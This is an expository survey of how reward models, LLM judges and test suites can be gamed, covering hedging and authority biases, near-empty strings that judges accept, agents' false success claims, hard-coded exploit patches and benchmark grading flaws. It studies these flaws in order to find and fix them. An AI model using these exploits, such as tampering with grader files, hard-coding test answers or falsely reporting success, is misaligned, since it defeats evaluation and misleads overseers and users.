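Wang and colleagues also used their counterfactual pairs to measure formatting preferences in Skywork-V2-8B, which Fein and colleagues call Skywork-Llama-8B. They tested it on 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets and, separately, on 64 requests for how-to guides on everyday tasks. The numbers are average changes in reward when the feature is present.

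| Feature | Broad prompts | How-to prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | +0.39 | +1.04 |
| Lists | +0.02 | +2.30 |
| Italics | −0.60 | −0.74 |
| Exclamation marks | −1.02 | −0.64 |
| Links | −0.84 | −0.10 |
| Affirmative opening, such as "Sure" | −0.48 | −0.86 |
| Emoji | −2.20 | −1.48 |

Only bold text raised the reward on the broad prompts. Lists made no measurable difference on those prompts, but on how-to prompts they added 2.30 to the reward, which under the Bradley-Terry formula gives the version with a list a 91% chance of beating the one without. An auditor who tested lists only on a general sample would have concluded that they don't affect this model's reward. Emoji lowered the reward on both sets.

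These measurements include only the reward, not a trusted judge's verdict, so they don't show which of the preferences are biases. Steps in a how-to guide are often easier to follow as a list, so the +2.30 may be partly or wholly justified.

Memory can be an unreliable guide to whether a reward model favours or penalises a formatting feature. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) tries to correct a bias towards exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", because some reward models score them higher. Skywork-V2-8B gives lower scores both to exclamation marks and to openings like "Sure!". It also strongly penalises emoji, although French voters slightly favoured answers that contained them.

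Length and layout are therefore worth testing on a new grader, but the searcher has to find out from the test which way they shift the score. On the maths problems, length affected the score for all five reward models, but only one gave longer answers higher scores. This means checking both a padded and a trimmed answer, and possibly repeating the check for each kind of prompt.

Bias tests need the same precaution. Many pad only the worse of two answers, which can reveal a grader that rewards padding but makes a grader that penalizes it look more accurate. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) therefore pads the better answer as well, since a grader may treat padding as either thorough or long-winded.

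## Confidence, authority and unsupported claims

A grader that can't easily check a claim may judge it by its tone or the authorities it cites. Someone grading a medical answer might need ten minutes to look up the recommended dose, but can see in a second that the answer sounds certain and cites a journal. Like length, these signals often accompany good work, until a model learns to produce them without the knowledge behind them.

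Researchers have tested four such signals:

- *Confident tone*: "The answer is 12" instead of "I think the answer is 12".
- *Authority or majority opinion*: a citation, an expert's name, or a note that most reviewers liked the answer.
- *Agreement with the user*: an answer that repeats what the user already believes.
- *A bare claim of success*: a statement that the work is finished or correct, with nothing to show for it.

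A searcher would do better to treat these four as separate kinds of flaw than to group them as "believes unsupported claims". Graders differ widely in which of the four affect their scores, and some signals that ought to raise a score lower it instead.

### Human raters

The studies of human raters are the oldest, and the models they used are now far out of date. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) had models answer in a more or less assertive style and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. The researchers also marked a set of answers themselves, more carefully. Compared with the researchers, the crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the answer was assertive. Tone therefore affected what people believed as well as which answer they liked, so asking raters to grade accuracy separately doesn't solve the problem.

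Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied how training on human feedback changes a model's answers. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct, on questions about long texts and on programming problems. After training, the model's answers convinced people more often but were no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programming problems. A programmer with a debugger and several hours would catch more of the wrong programs, but people who label training data rarely have that much time for each one.

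### Reward models

A reward model can't look anything up, so a confident tone may sway it too. Fein and colleagues tested this on the same five reward models they used for length. They took multiple-choice questions on maths, general knowledge and reasoning, and wrote each answer either plainly or after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They argue that a reward model capable of the task should rank the four combinations as follows, where r is the reward:

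r(right) ≥ r(hedged right) ≥ r(hedged wrong) ≥ r(wrong)

A hedge makes a right answer slightly less useful, but it makes a wrong answer less harmful because it warns the reader.

All five models reversed the bottom of this ranking, generally scoring plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Skywork-Llama-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time, scored the hedged wrong answer higher on only 0.7% of the maths questions. The one exception was the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong options, where it scored the hedged version higher 62.6% of the time.

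Hedging also made right answers score below wrong ones. When only the right answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On the maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged right answer above an unhedged wrong one just 26.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

To test agreement with the user, the team kept only questions that a reward model got right without a suggestion, then added a suggested answer to the user's message. The table shows how often each model favoured that suggestion and the penalty for hedging.

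| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged (points) | Favours the user's wrong answer | Favours the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 30.8% | 89.3% |

Some of the DeBERTa model's switching must come from sensitivity to any change in the prompt rather than from deference. It had answered all of these questions correctly, yet it kept its answer only 60.2% of the time after the user suggested the same one. The AllenAI model's results look much more like deference, since it almost always chose the user's answer when that answer was right and usually chose it when it was wrong.

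The two flaws also don't vary together across models. Hedging reduced accuracy by almost the same amount for Skywork-Qwen-8B and the AllenAI model, but the AllenAI model sided with mistaken users more than twice as often. An auditor who found one flaw would still need to test for the other.

### Authority and majority opinion

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, measured how authority and similar cues change the scores given by seven LLM judges. Each judge read a question and one answer and gave a score from 1 to 10. The team then added a cue without changing the facts in the answer and compared the scores. Each cue had one version meant to raise the score and one meant to lower it. The majority-opinion cue was a note reporting either that 92% of reviewers found the answer helpful or that 87% found it unhelpful. The prestige cue was "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" at the start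 of the answer.

The table gives the average change in score across nine benchmarks for one judge, Llama-3.1-8B, whose average score without cues was 5.84. A negative number means the judge gave the answer a lower score.

| Cue | Version meant to raise the score | Version meant to lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Academic authority (citations) | +0.02 | −0.79 |
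| Prestige of the source | +0.01 | −0.38 |
| Claim about careful revision | +0.78 | −0.57 |

The favourable citations and model names had no measurable effect, and praise from 92% of reviewers lowered the score by almost half a point. Perhaps any note about reviewers lowers the score by about that much, in which case the bad reviews themselves account for roughly 1.1 points of the 1.56-point drop. Only the bare statement that someone had carefully revised the answer clearly helped, raising the average score on all nine benchmarks by 0.41 to 1.15 points.

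Only cues that raise a score are useful to a model trying to score well. Bad reviews can make a judge underrate good work, but the model has no reason to attach them to its own answer. An auditor who tested this judge only with citations and famous names would conclude that it resists unsupported claims, even though one plain sentence about careful revision would have raised the score.

For all seven judges, unfavourable cues changed scores more than favourable ones did. Unfavourable cues lowered scores by an average of between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Favourable cues raised them by an average of only 0.02 to 0.24 points, and even that average excludes the two types of favourable cue that had the opposite effect.

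Authority can matter more when a judge compares two labelled answers. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, gave GPT-4o 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions from Reddit. It picked the first answer 62% of the time when labels attributed the first to a human expert and the second to an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. Dates had a larger effect. GPT-4o picked the first answer 72% of the time when labels dated the first to 2025 and the second to 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were swapped.

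A comparison like this can't show whether the "expert" label helped one answer or the "unknown source" label hurt the other. Xu and colleagues' results make the second explanation at least plausible. Reading the judges' explanations wouldn't have exposed the problem, because none of them mentioned a label.

### Answers with almost nothing in them

Some judges accept answers that contain no argument. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that decide whether a response matches a reference answer. The researchers noticed the problem when a model in training began to earn rewards for responses that were little more than opening phrases. They then submitted ten near-empty responses, including "Thought process:", "Solution", a colon and a blank space, on five sets of questions.

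Llama-3-70B accepted these responses 80.6% of the time on average and Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 66.8% of the time. The average rates were lower for GPT-4o (14.6%), Claude 4 Sonnet (12.4%) and OpenAI's o1 (6.0%), but some individual rates were much higher. On grade-school maths, o1 accepted "Thought process:" 34% of the time.

Llama-3-70B accepted the blank space on 88.5% of the grade-school problems. A judge's respect for confident claims can't explain this, because a blank space claims nothing. It might explain why a judge accepts "Thought process:", which can be read as a bare claim that reasoning will follow.

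Another possibility is that the judge assesses the wrong text, and approves because the reference answer is a good answer to the question. Removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on grade-school maths and from 78.7% to 2.8% on the harder MATH benchmark, which supports this explanation. But on a set of general reasoning questions, acceptance only fell from 62.3% to 50.1%, so this can't fully explain the approvals.

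A judge's name alone is a poor guide to whether a given string will fool it, because the set-up also matters a great deal. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tried 13 types of trick on 471 maths problems, and their version of Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty symbols 0.4% of the time. Zhao and colleagues had found that the same model accepted a colon on 86.6% of MATH problems. The two studies used different prompts and problems.

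Huang and colleagues also tried prefixes that assert correctness, along the lines of "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct". These fooled Qwen2.5-72B in 1.3% of cases and R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, the judge that accepted a lone "{" on most problems, in 35.0%. Training the latter to check answers had made it more accurate on ordinary answers but had raised this rate from 21.7%.

Newer judges are less vulnerable to the best-known strings. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of 471 problems and "True" on 0.4%, and rejected every other string they tried. Qwen3.6-35B accepted "Thought process:" on only 3.2% but accepted "{" on 84.7%. Knowing that judges sometimes accept near-empty answers is therefore more useful than remembering the famous phrase, because it would soon lead someone to try a symbol.

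A judge that rejects the known strings may still accept others like them. Gupta and Joshi describe an attack that searches a judge's own likely outputs for text that triggers acceptance. It raised the false-positive rate above 90% on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. They treat this as an upper bound, since more realistic added text worked 27.5% to 58% of the time on judges built on Llama and at most 23% on those built on Qwen or Gemma.

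### False claims of success

Agents can also report that they have finished a task when they haven't. An airline agent may tell a customer that a refund is on its way while the booking system has no record of one. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this *false success* and tests whether LLM judges can spot it. Its main data are 9,876 runs on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program checks the final state of the database.

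Advani measures the judges by AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

None of the five judges scored above 0.65 with any prompt. The best result was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading transcripts without the agent's closing message. Prompts that told the judge to work through a checklist or go step by step did no better. Giving the judge the benchmark's own specification of a correct result didn't help either; Sonnet scored 0.632 with it.

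The judges did much worse than chance when Advani tested whether they could tell false successes from honest failures, in which the agent admitted that it couldn't complete the task. Their AUROC ranged from 0.18 to 0.30, which means they usually found the honest failure more suspicious. The agent hadn't completed the task in either case, so a model trained against these judges would gain by claiming success.

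Judges can also miss false successes for reasons other than confident wording. On AppWorld, a second benchmark, agents operate personal apps through code, and the judges saw only the list of actions. Their AUROC for telling false successes from honest failures was still at most 0.54. According to Advani, they treated a long and complex series of actions as a sign that the agent had finished, which is closer to a bias toward length than a bias toward confident claims. All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models might do better.

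*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that invented reports of progress generally sway judges of web agents more than a confident style does.

### What helps

Training on the right counterexamples can fix a known flaw with relatively little extra data. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 model-written solutions down to their first sentence, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on this mixture accepted the ten near-empty responses 0.1% of the time on average, although none of the ten was in the added data. It agreed with human verdicts as often as GPT-4o did. But the test strings closely resembled the training fragments, and the team left open whether the fix would also cover phrases at the end of an answer, such as a claim to have checked the work.

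Huang and colleagues recommend judges trained to return only a verdict. Two such models, from the xVerify series, accepted no more than 1.1% of the bad answers for any of six representative tricks. The researchers suggest that a trick has more chances to influence a judge that writes out its reasoning. Omitting the reasoning isn't enough on its own, because Qwen2.5-72B accepted two-thirds of the near-empty responses when it answered without written reasoning. Training a model specifically to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones probably matters more.

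Putting a fixed rule in front of the judge offers limited protection. The rule-based maths checkers that Huang and colleagues tested were almost never wrong when they accepted an answer, but they rejected about 14% of correct ones. A common remedy is to pass the rejected answers to an LLM judge. This recovers the missed answers but also brings back the judge's flaw, because a lone "{" will fail the rule and go straight to the judge.

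For reward models, the method that Fein and colleagues used on length also reduced the average penalty for hedging to less than 2 points for every model. A related repair can make a model worse. The team added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured how well each model's preferred label tracked whether it could pick the right answer. Erasing the confidence directions raised that correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, which had apparently been using the information well. Erasing them at half strength left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation about the same as before the repair.

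A simple classifier can catch false success better than an LLM judge. Advani trained one on word patterns in agents' transcripts, and it reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on new tasks. If a company reviewed 10% of runs, the classifier would catch 72% of false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. The comparison favours the classifier because it learned from labelled runs that the judges never saw. Its AUROC fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure to sound confident, both the classifier and the judges changed their verdict in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases.

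Checking the evidence should work better than looking for suspicious wording. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews judges that run code, reread files, query databases or search the web before they decide. A judge that can open the booking system doesn't have to take the agent's word for the refund. The measured gains are uneven so far. The survey compares five such judges on three benchmarks, but these mostly test whether a judge shares people's preferences, where there may be little to look up. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well these judges catch false claims.

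Results from Tau2-bench hint that outside checks discourage false claims. On the airline and retail tasks, where only the agent had access to the system, false successes made up 45% and 48% of failures. On the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, they made up 3%. Advani cautions that the telecom figure comes from a single domain with 15 false successes, and that the telecom tasks may differ in other ways.

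## What test suites leave unchecked

Padding and confident wording don't help a program pass a test suite, but the suite covers only a tiny sample of possible inputs. Even a function that takes one whole number has more possible inputs than anyone could try, so whoever writes the tests picks a few, usually ones that came to mind while writing their own solution.

### A leap-year function with three tests

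A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. Suppose a developer wants a function for this rule and writes three tests: 2023 should return False, 2024 should return True and 1900 should return False. This program passes all three:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0
```

The % sign gives the remainder after division. The program has no rule for years divisible by 400, so it returns False for 2000, which was a leap year. The tests miss this mistake because the only century year they include is not a leap year. A fourth test, on 2000, catches it.

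Someone who can read the tests could pass the original three with `return year == 2024`. The test on 2000 catches this too, but `return year in (2000, 2024)` passes all four. Over the 400 years from 1801 to 2200, the honest mistake gives one wrong answer and the longer cheat gives 95. Testing ten of those years at random would expose the cheat about 93% of the time and the honest mistake about 2.5% of the time. Random inputs are good at catching code that memorises the tests, but somebody has to think of the rare special cases.

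### Gaps that recur

People who write tests also miss boundary cases like the year 2000. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, found an example in HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks. The reference solution for checking dates lacked a pair of brackets, so it rejected every date on the 31st of a month, including 31 December 1999. None of the original tests exposed the error.

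Other code works on the examples in the tests but fails on different inputs. ChatGPT wrote a HumanEval function that should return the elements two lists share, in sorted order. It sorted them and then converted the result to a Python set, which doesn't preserve order, but the output happened to be correct for the benchmark's few small examples. Hard-coding is the deliberate version of this. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) describes a patch to the astronomy library Astropy that should have handled documentation for every property of a class but worked only for a property named "bar", the name used in the test.

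Tests also tend to check what a function returns but not its side effects, such as what it stores or changes elsewhere. One patch in Rajan's audit encoded data but kept the information needed to decode it only in the program's memory, so the data became unreadable once the program closed. A test that encodes and decodes in a single run can't detect this.

Some requirements appear in the task description but in none of the tests. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a language model create about 1,500 coding tasks, with descriptions and tests, to train a small agent. Across the five batches, the average share of a description's requirements that matched at least one grading test ranged from only 28.1% to 37.6%. The projects' existing tests may have covered some of the rest. In the worst cases, the tests have nothing to do with the request. Rajan found two training tasks whose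 tests checked only unrelated changes that a developer had made at the same time, so a patch could ignore the reported problem and still earn full reward.

### Repair programs that deleted the feature

Researchers ran into this problem well before language models could write useful code. Around 2012, several automatic repair systems for C programs generated many small edits to the faulty code and accepted any that passed the project's tests. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the patches from three of these systems in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*.

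GenProg, the best-known automatic program repair system, reported 414 patches, of which only five were correct. Only 110 gave the right output even on the inputs in the test suite. The other 304 passed because the checking scripts were faulty. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error.

Of the 110 patches that did pass, 104 amounted to deleting a piece of code or leaving a function early. For the other two systems, the counts were 37 of 44 and 22 of 27. Deletion often passes the tests because one test triggers the bug and no other test uses the feature around it. In libtiff, for example, the accepted patches removed a faulty safety check against oversized numbers, which reopened a vulnerability that let attackers run their own code. Another patch left the compression tool gzip unable to decompress ordinary files.

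Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that only removes functionality. On GenProg's benchmark of 105 defects, Kali found passing patches for 27 and correct patches for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg. Kali is an early example of search with a prior. The comparison is biased toward Kali, though, because its designers had learned the pattern from patches to the same defects.

The team also fixed the checking scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and repeated the GenProg runs that had produced them. GenProg found 13 new patches, all wrong. After the team added two more tests, it found none. The better tests eliminated the bad patches but did not lead GenProg to any correct fixes, perhaps because its small edits could rarely produce one.

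### Why coverage is a weak guide

Liu and colleagues measured how much wrong code passes the HumanEval tests. They had ChatGPT suggest difficult inputs and altered these automatically to make many more, which raised the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764. They then compared each program's output with that of a corrected reference solution. GPT-4, the best of the 26 models they tried, passed 145 of the 164 tasks with the original tests but only 125 with the larger suite, so about one in seven of its accepted programs was wrong. Of the 164 original reference solutions, 18 were also defective.

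Developers often judge a test suite by its **code coverage**, the share of a program's lines or branches (the routes it can take at a decision) that the tests run. In the leap-year example, the three original tests run every line of the wrong program and try both outcomes of each condition, so coverage is complete. The missing rule doesn't lower coverage because there is no code for it.

Liu and colleagues also looked for small sets of tests that performed nearly as well as the full suite. They kept the original tests and added others, chosen in three ways. The table shows how many of GPT-4's 20 newly exposed programs each set caught.

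| What the selected tests had to do | Average tests per task | Wrong GPT-4 programs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original suite, nothing added | 9.6 | 0 of 20 |
| Reach every branch that the full suite reaches | 11.3 | 4 of 20 |
| Detect the same deliberately planted bugs | 11.4 | 9 of 20 |
| Detect the same wrong programs by other models | 13.8 | 16 of 20 |
| Full suite | 764 | 20 of 20 |

Tests chosen to match the full suite's coverage missed most of the wrong programs. Choosing tests that caught other models' errors worked far better, which suggests that different models' errors tend to fall into the same gaps in a given suite. All the evidence comes from the same 164 tasks, so it doesn't show whether a suite for a new task would have similar gaps.

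Results for ordinary software are similar. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) built 31,000 test suites by randomly selecting from the developers' tests for five large Java programs, planted small bugs in the programs, and counted how many each suite detected. Among suites with the same number of tests, coverage correlated only weakly to moderately with the number of bugs detected, and stricter kinds of coverage were no better. The number of tests was the stronger predictor (*It Will Never Work in Theory* blog, 2021).

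Gopinath and colleagues did find that coverage correlated with better bug detection across roughly 200 Java projects. Both results can be true if high coverage is mostly a sign of thorough testing. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend using coverage to find untested code, but not as a goal. A developer told to reach 90% coverage can do so with tests that run the code but check very little, an example of Goodhart's law.

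### Wrong patches that pass real projects' tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives an issue and the project's code and must write a patch. The tests come from the project. Some fail before the original developer's fix and pass after it, and others check that existing features still work. The developer's fix, called the **gold patch**, is the reference for comparing other fixes.

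Rajan used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, to attack 49 of these tasks. Rajan gave it the issue, the tests that a fix must pass and the start of the gold patch, and asked for patches that would pass without solving the issue. On 14 tasks, at least one patch passed. To check whether these patches were exploits, Rajan ran them and the gold patch on further inputs and compared the results. Three tasks were excluded because every passing patch was the gold patch with trivial differences. On the remaining 11 tasks (22.4% of the 49), at least one passing patch behaved differently from the gold patch. One of these patches checked which function had called the patched code and applied the fix only when the caller was one of the two tests.

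A patch can behave differently from the gold patch and still be a reasonable solution. Rajan read the patches and counted eight tasks with a genuine hack. Only four tasks showed the difference on an input that the issue describes. The 49 tasks come from two of the 12 projects, and the rate depends on the attacker, since a newer model found exploits on many more tasks.

These patches came from a model that had instructions to cheat. Rajan also examined ordinary work, including 5,016 agent runs from SWE-smith, a collection of tasks with artificial bugs. Its makers had kept each run because the final patch passed the tests, then trained another coding agent on them. Rajan executed 873 patches that differed in their code from the gold patch:

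- 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the gold patch on at least one input.
- 169 (19.4%) did so on an input that the issue describes.
- 60 (6.9%) were wrong fixes, according to a review of those 169 by Claude Opus 5.5.

Most of the other differences were harmless, such as listing results in another order. A second model reviewed the same cases. Both models agreed that 6.4% of the patches were wrong, and 10.5% were judged wrong by at least one model. No person labelled any of the cases. One of the wrong fixes recognised the test's random numbers and returned answers from a table. Another removed the security checks from a login service. The agent trained on this data therefore learned partly from exploits that had passed the tests.

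Similar checks on other passing patches gave lower rates.

| Source of the passing patches | Patches checked | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith training data | 873 | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym training data | 485 | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces training data | 384 | 2.3% |
| Top five models on DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark | 1,344 | 0.9% |

The last two rates are low partly because Rajan used stricter criteria for them. On DeepSWE, a patch counted as wrong only if three separate model reviews agreed. Rajan notes that another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark, using different models, runs and rules. Such a large gap on one benchmark is reason not to read much into the differences between rows. None of these figures is a false-positive rate, which would also require the number of wrong patches that the tests rejected.

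### Hollow programs

*Terminal Wrench* covers tasks that agents carry out at a command line, such as configuring a server or training a small model. The researchers told models to look for ways to cheat the tests on 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks and confirmed exploits on 331 of them, or 18%. The rate was fairly similar in all five, ranging from 13% to 24%.

Of 3,632 successful exploit runs, the researchers labelled 2,243 (62%) as hollow implementations, programs that pass the tests but contain no real logic. They labelled 1,071 (29%) as faked outputs, and a run could have both labels. Replacing system tools or libraries, a form of tampering with the scoring process, was less common (428 runs).

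These numbers are weaker evidence of concentration than they look, because "hollow implementation" is as broad a label as RH-Detect's "evaluation gaming", and they are counts of runs rather than flaws. The researchers stress that the exploits are specific to each task and don't rely on a weakness in the shared software that runs the tests. A stub that passes one suite will usually fail the next, and no single repair would stop them all. A searcher who knows the pattern will try a stub early, but still has to work out what each suite accepts.

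A grader can be unsound even when attempts to exploit it fail. Rajan had an agent attack 61 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science, which grades scientific results such as fitted measurements, and it never succeeded. Rajan also deliberately corrupted correct results for 40 tasks, for example by scaling the numbers or shuffling the rows, and five graders accepted clearly wrong results. One of them checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks even when the locations the task asked for were blank.

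### Tests that reject correct work

A test written for one developer's fix can also be too strict, because it may check details that only that developer chose. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified largely to deal with this problem. In OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution. One test required the exact wording of a warning that was not in the issue. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks for this or other problems, such as vague descriptions. These rates lean high because an objection from any one of a task's three reviewers was enough.

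The reviewers had to rate every task for tests that reject good work, but had only an optional comment box for reporting tests that accept bad work. This may partly explain why Rajan's attacks still succeeded on the cleaned-up benchmark.

OpenAI later found that strict tests had survived the review too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems in 59.4%:

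- 35.5% had tests that insisted on particular implementation details.
- 18.8% had tests for features that the description didn't mention.
- 5.1% had other problems.

The article's summary attributes the whole 59.4% to tests that reject correct solutions, while its detailed findings refer to faults in the tests, the task descriptions or both. The figure also applies only to the 138 hard tasks that OpenAI audited. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark.

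In one of the flawed tasks, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the task description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. Tests like this favour a model whose training data included the original fix. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning reproduced a parameter name from the project's release notes, and the tests required that name.

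OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Engineers identified 249 broken tasks, and a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, identified 200. This time the audit looked for both errors. For 9.4% of the tasks, the problem engineers chose most often was weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The figure in the agent-assisted review was 4.1%.

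A searcher can't directly exploit a test that rejects good work. But if a suite rejects every legitimate solution, GRPO will strongly reinforce any exploit that passes, as it does on problems the policy can't solve.

### Adding tests without adding errors

The obvious way to fix a weak suite is to add a test that blocks the exploit, as the test on 2000 did for the leap-year function. Language models can write such tests easily, but the new tests may reject correct code. When Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests against known exploits, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9%) failed on the gold patch. One required a function that encodes special characters in web pages to decode them instead.

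Asking another model to check the tests did not solve the problem. In one experiment, an LLM judge read the new tests and concluded that they had repaired seven of eight hackable tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. Rajan later ran every new test and required it to pass on the gold patch and fail on the wrong patch. With that rule and newer models, the method produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-smith data.

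Each such test is only sure to block the patch that prompted it, and even a large repair effort can leave similar exploits open. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours on a second version, in which they repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks. Rajan then used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to attack 100 tasks from the new version, once with the tests hidden and once with them visible, and found exploits on 23. Nobody ran the same attack on the first version, so it's unclear how many exploits the repair removed. Some of the remaining exploits closely resemble the leap-year cheat. One patch handled database queries with a table of the 16 queries in the tests, and another added a security option that blocked only the two inputs in the tests.

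## Scoring programs that trust the agent's output

The leap-year cheats passed because the developer tested too few years. Testing every year from 1801 to 2200 would catch any mistake in that range. Those tests are sound, but the scoring process is weak if the test script saves its verdict in a file that the agent can edit. The agent could then record 400 passes without writing a leap-year function at all.

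A **trust boundary** is the line between the parts of a system the grader can trust and the parts the agent controls. The grader should check anything that crosses the line, such as a file, a log or a program. **Isolation** means enforcing the line, usually by running the grader in its own container (a sealed-off environment that behaves like a separate computer) and copying in only the work to be graded. The design in *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) assumes that benchmark authors write sound grading code. It does not assume that benchmarks run this code safely, because many run their tests in the environment the agent has just modified.

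SWE-bench Verified's scoring program restored the official test files before grading but left in place other files that the agent had added, and the testing tool loaded some of those automatically. An agent could therefore add a file that changed every reported result to a pass.

### The BenchJack audit

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues at UC Berkeley looked for such weaknesses in ten popular agent benchmarks. They first reviewed past cases of reward hacking and sorted their causes into eight classes. They then built BenchJack, a system that has a coding agent audit a benchmark in three steps. The agent maps how the benchmark computes its scores and where a model's output enters the process, then checks the code for each class. Finally, it writes an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official scoring program, without altering the benchmark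 beforehand.

The last column of the table gives the number of benchmarks on which each class was a main flaw. The column adds up to 14 because four benchmarks had two main flaws.

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent can change what the grader uses | 4 |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader accepts a log or result file that the agent could have written | 4 |
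| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers | 2 |
| Code execution in the grader | The grader runs text from the agent as code | 2 |
| Weak string matching | A loose comparison accepts an answer that lists many possibilities | 1 |
| Logic gaps | The scoring code skips a check or treats an error as a pass | 1 |
| Judge prompt injection | The answer contains instructions that an LLM judge may follow | 0 |
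| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task doesn't require | 0 |

BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws and produced a working exploit for each of the ten benchmarks. On nine of them, the exploit got a near-perfect score without solving any tasks. These scores ranged from 79 of 88 tasks on SkillsBench to all 731 on SWE-bench Pro. The tenth benchmark, AgentBench, combines several types of task, and the exploit passed all 300 of its database tasks but none of the other 603.

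These results show that the exploits were possible, but the researchers used a script in place of a model and did not test whether a real model would find or use them. At least one result also seems to overstate what an agent could do. An LLM judge grades some WebArena tasks, and the script supplied the judge's replies as well as the agent's, which a real agent couldn't normally do.

But an audit can miss exploits. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reported that the same team's exploit agent scored 73% on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, in an audit published no later than April. BenchJack later passed all 369 OSWorld tasks.

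### What a guided scan can show

The BenchJack audit can't show that a few kinds of flaw cover most flaws. BenchJack's agent is instructed to check for each of the eight classes and label every flaw with one of them, and it has no label for anything else. All 219 flaws would therefore fall into the eight classes even if the benchmarks had just as many flaws of other kinds.

The paper's appendix describes a second mode, which skips the scan and immediately requests a working exploit. This mode could have served as a control, but Wang and colleagues did not use it for any of their reported results. The paper also assigns every hacked task to one of the eight classes.

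The audit is better evidence of recurrence, because a working exploit demonstrates a real flaw no matter what prompted the search. Still, the team already knew several of the benchmarks. SWE-bench was one of the past cases that the eight classes were based on. *Fake Scores, Real Consequences* describes an earlier audit by BenchJack's lead author that covered five of the other benchmarks. For that audit, the developers adjusted their detectors until the detectors caught all 50 known issues in a catalogue drawn from Terminal-Bench, SWE-bench and KernelBench.

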